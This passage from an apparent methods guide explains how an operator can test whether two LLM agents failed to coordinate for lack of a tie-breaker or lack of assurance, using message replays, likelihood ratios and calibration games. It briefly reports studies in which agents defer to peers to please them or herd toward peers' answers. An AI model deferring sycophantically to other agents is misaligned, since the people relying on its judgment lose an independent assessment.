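| One-way and two-way messages work equally well, with the same outcome whoever speaks | Assurance was probably missing, and one message was enough to supply it |
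| Messages work when A speaks but not when B speaks | A may be refusing to yield |
| A receiver correctly predicts what the sender will do but still insists on its own favourite | Refusal becomes more likely |
| Messages change neither the agents' actions nor their predictions | The agents are probably ignoring the messages |
| The agents usually succeed even without messages | The original failure may have been chance |

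The most useful evidence is whether changing the speaker changes the outcome, because this test doesn't depend on the success rates of human participants. Suppose nine one-way replays of battle of the sexes end in a match. If the speaker had no influence and each match were equally likely to fall on either agent's favourite, the chance of all nine falling on the speaker's favourite would be 1 in 512. In a stag hunt, both agents prefer joint stag, so changing the speaker shouldn't change which outcome counts as success.

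Refusal is harder to establish because the operator first needs to know whether the receiver understood the message. To check, the operator can copy the receiver after the message arrives, ask the copy what the partner will do, and discard the copy so that the question can't affect the replay. If the copy predicts that A will use A's own format, and B still uses a different one, misunderstanding becomes a less likely explanation.

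Even then, the agent may lose more by yielding than the operator thinks. Receivers with a strong preference sometimes held out in the York experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, and in some versions of chicken a player does better by ignoring an agreement than by accepting the worse role. The operator can test for this by raising the payoff for yielding. If the agent then yields, it was bargaining or protecting its user's interests, but if it holds out however high the payoff, that is a clearer case of refusal.

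An agent that chooses its own preferred option in every round may still be able to coordinate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 did this in battle of the sexes, where people typically learn to take turns. But a different way of prompting the model significantly improved coordination.

### A worked example

Suppose the agents succeed in nine of ten one-way replays (five replays with each speaker) and in five of ten two-way replays. These results are closer to the human success rates in Crawford's figures for battle of the sexes (95% with one-way messages and 55% with two-way) than to those for the stag hunt (53% and 90%).

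If each replay succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of *s* successes in *n* replays is proportional to

*p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The remaining factor, the number of orders in which the successes could occur, is the same for both profiles, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other. This gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one profile than under the other.

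| Result | Chance under the battle-of-the-sexes profile | Chance under the stag hunt profile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten one-way replays succeed | 31.5% | 1.55% | 20 |
| Five of ten two-way replays succeed | 23.4% | 0.15% | 157 |
| Both | 7.4% | 0.0023% | about 3,200 |

The results favour the battle-of-the-sexes profile by about 3,200 to 1. Most of that ratio comes from the two-way replays, because five failures in ten would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 90%.

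The odds of a missing tie-breaker depend on the operator's view before the test as well as on the 3,200 to 1 ratio. An operator who had thought missing assurance ten times as likely should now put the odds at about 320 to 1 in favour of a missing tie-breaker. The calculation also compares only two explanations, and both may be wrong. Suppose A never yields, so all five replays with A speaking succeed and all five with B speaking fail, while half of the two-way replays succeed. Someone who pooled the one-way results would see five successes in ten and find the stag hunt profile favoured by about 25 to 1. Keeping the two speakers' results separate would show that the one-way replays succeeded only when A spoke.

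The ratio is also only as reliable as the success rates used to calculate it, and AI agents may not succeed at the same rates as people. The table below keeps the same results, nine in ten and five in ten, but changes the assumed success rates for agents with one-way and two-way messages.

| Rates if a tie-breaker is missing (one-way, two-way) | Rates if assurance is missing (one-way, two-way) | Likelihood ratio |
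|---|---|---|
| 95%, 55% | 53%, 90% | about 3,200 |
| 80%, 60% | 60%, 80% | about 51 |
| 70%, 60% | 60%, 70% | about 6 |
| 95%, 55% | 72%, 70% | about 5 |

The last row uses the stag hunt rates that Charness and the Manchester team found with the 1992 payoffs. Replacing one laboratory's results with those of two others reduces the ratio from 3,200 to 5.

More replays can make up for success rates that are close together. If the agents' success rates stayed the same over four times as many replays, a ratio of 6 would grow to about 1,200. But the replays have to be independent. If the software chooses words with little randomness, ten replays may be nearly identical. If they carry only as much information as two independent replays, the original ratio of 3,200 shrinks to 5. Varying the wording of the prompt slightly between replays would help, and would also show whether the result depends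 on a particular phrase.

### When a stag hunt resembles battle of the sexes

Extra replays don't help if the assumed profiles are wrong. In the level-k model, two players who think at least two steps ahead reach joint stag as reliably after a one-way message as after two-way messages. Such agents might succeed in all ten replays under both protocols. The calculation with the human rates would then favour battle of the sexes by about 2.5 to 1, even though the agents were playing a stag hunt.

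Payoffs like those in Aumann's game could cause a much worse error. The Manchester 900 game produced 84% joint stag with one-way messages in Barcelona and 18.5% with two-way messages in Manchester. Agents with those rates would typically succeed in about eight of ten one-way replays and two of ten two-way replays. That result would favour the battle-of-the-sexes profile over the 1992 stag hunt profile by about 76,000 to 1, and more replays would make the wrong answer look even more certain.

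Swapping which agent speaks guards against both errors. If the agents end up at joint stag whichever of them speaks, they didn't need a message to decide whose favourite to choose, whatever the rates are. The operator can also test whether the agents had a motive to mislead each other by changing the payoffs so that a hare hunter no longer gains when its partner hunts stag. If two-way messages then begin to work, the agents had probably been discounting announcements of stag because an agent would have made them whatever it planned to do.

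### Copies of the same model

Two copies of a model may break ties the same way without communicating, which can help them when they need to match but make them fail when they need to choose differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and a group of people on open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

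Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar contrast between the two games when agents could not send messages. They ran thirteen models against copies of themselves in single rounds and told each agent that its partner was the same model. Several did well in the stag hunt but badly in battle of the sexes. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in battle of the sexes, on a scale where 0 is the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest models tested, did better than equilibrium in nearly every type of game, including battle of the sexes.

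If agents can match without messages, the test may not reveal that they lack a tie-breaker for conflicting announcements. Two copies of an agent that receive conflicting announcements might both choose the option their prompts list first, and so match every time. Two-way messages would then seem to work, even though the agents matched because of the list order. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models mostly picked the first-listed option in simple coordination games, but matched in only 47% of cases in battle of the sexes without messages.

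To look for such habits, the operator can change the order and names of the options between replays, as Sinishaw and colleagues did. The operator can also replace one of the agents with a different model. If the agents then stop matching, a shared habit had probably been breaking the tie. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than copies, whether or not agreement was rewarded. Telling an agent that its partner is different is a poor substitute, since descriptions of the partner had little average effect on outcomes in the same experiment.

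A one-way protocol also singles out one agent, which might break the tie even without a message, as it might have done in 1989. The operator can separate this effect from the effect of the message by telling both agents that A is the designated speaker but not letting A say anything. The label alone may do little. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to choose targets at the same time without messages. When their answers were as predictable as the software allowed, they completed no episodes in the competitive setting, whether or not the prompt named one of them leader and another follower.

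### Obedience, turn order and ignored messages

A receiver may follow a message because its training has made it deferential. Such a receiver would adopt whatever the speaker proposed, so almost any failure could seem to be a missing tie-breaker. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a study by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models shifted towards their peers' answers, though larger models were more independent. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes models that agree to please from models that defer because they are unsure. An unsure agent that follows a message may have needed a tie-breaker, but an agent that agrees to please would follow it whether or not it needed one.

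People are selective about which suggestions they follow. In the experiment Crawford describes, participants mostly disregarded unfair public suggestions and coordinated on inefficient ones only 17–25% of the time. The operator can test whether an agent is selective by having the speaker request an action that is worse for the receiver whatever the speaker does. If the receiver complies, it is following the request regardless of its own payoff, and its behaviour in the one-way replays is weak evidence about why the agents originally failed.

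The apparent source of a message can matter too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the supposed holder of a belief can influence a model more than the information in the belief. When Lorè and colleagues showed Qwen its own words as though they came from its partner, its expected rate of switching actions fell by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 when they presented the partner's words as Qwen's own. Replays should therefore place the message where a partner's message would normally appear, not among the user's instructions. Repeating some replays with the same words but no named sender would show how much the source affects the response.

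Turn order can break ties even if the operator didn't intend it to. If B can read A's announcement before writing its own, B can agree to it, so the two-way replays could succeed even though the agents had lacked a tie-breaker. Speaking first may also give an agent an advantage. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened a debate won more often than chance, and in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), average prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer.

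Speaking first isn't an advantage in every task. *CalBench* (2026) had agents schedule meetings and found that those who spoke first revealed more private information but ended up with schedules that were no better or worse for them. Holding back the first message until both agents have written removes the most obvious effect of speaking order. The operator should also alternate which agent the software asks first and compare the outcomes. A difference would mean that order still matters, perhaps because one message appears above the other on the page.

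Agents may also ignore messages, which can look like a refusal to yield. *CooperBench* (2026) examined pairs of coding agents whose work was incompatible, in some cases even after both had described their plans. The agents consistently failed to update their beliefs about what their partners were doing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents may forget a message or read an instruction not to do something as an instruction to do it.

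The simplest check is to reverse the message and change nothing else. If A announces the other format and neither B's prediction nor its action changes, B isn't using the message. Moving the message to just before the decision may show whether B had lost track of it. If B's prediction changes but its action doesn't, B has understood the message, and refusal becomes a more likely explanation.

### Calibrating on games with known payoffs

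Many of these problems arise from using human success rates in place of the agents' own. The operator can first measure the agents' rates by running the same agents, with the same four protocols, in games whose payoffs are known, and then use those rates in the likelihood calculation. With a hundred plays of each game under each protocol, the operator could estimate a success rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points.

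*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides suitable games. Its battle of the sexes gives the players 10 and 7 points if they match, and a second version swaps which option each player prefers, so that a bias towards one label isn't mistaken for coordination. It also has two stag hunts. To hunt stag, a player needs to be at least 67% sure that the partner will do the same in one, and at least 75% sure in the other. In both, a hare hunter earns one point more if the partner hunts stag, so Aumann's argument applies. The operator should add a game with the 1992 payoffs, in which a hare hunter gains nothing from a false announcement.

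Checking that the test can detect refusal requires an agent that is known to refuse. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that cooperation in battle of the sexes dropped sharply when the prompt described agents as selfish, so that description is a reasonable starting point. A stronger prompt would instruct one agent never to give up its favourite option. If the test can't pick out that agent, it has little chance of detecting a less obvious refusal. Swapping the two agents' instructions would show whether the refusal comes from the prompt or from the model.

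The calibration games should resemble the task that failed, because the wording of a prompt can change success rates, as it may have done in El Mir and colleagues' four-player stag hunt. Rates from a bare table of payoffs may therefore not apply to two agents negotiating over data formats. It is better to keep the original instructions and change only what each outcome is worth. In one version, each company would prefer its own format. In the other, both would prefer the new format, but either would lose money if it switched alone. If the agents succeed in the same pattern in both versions, the operator can't use the test to tell which of the two causes explains their failure.
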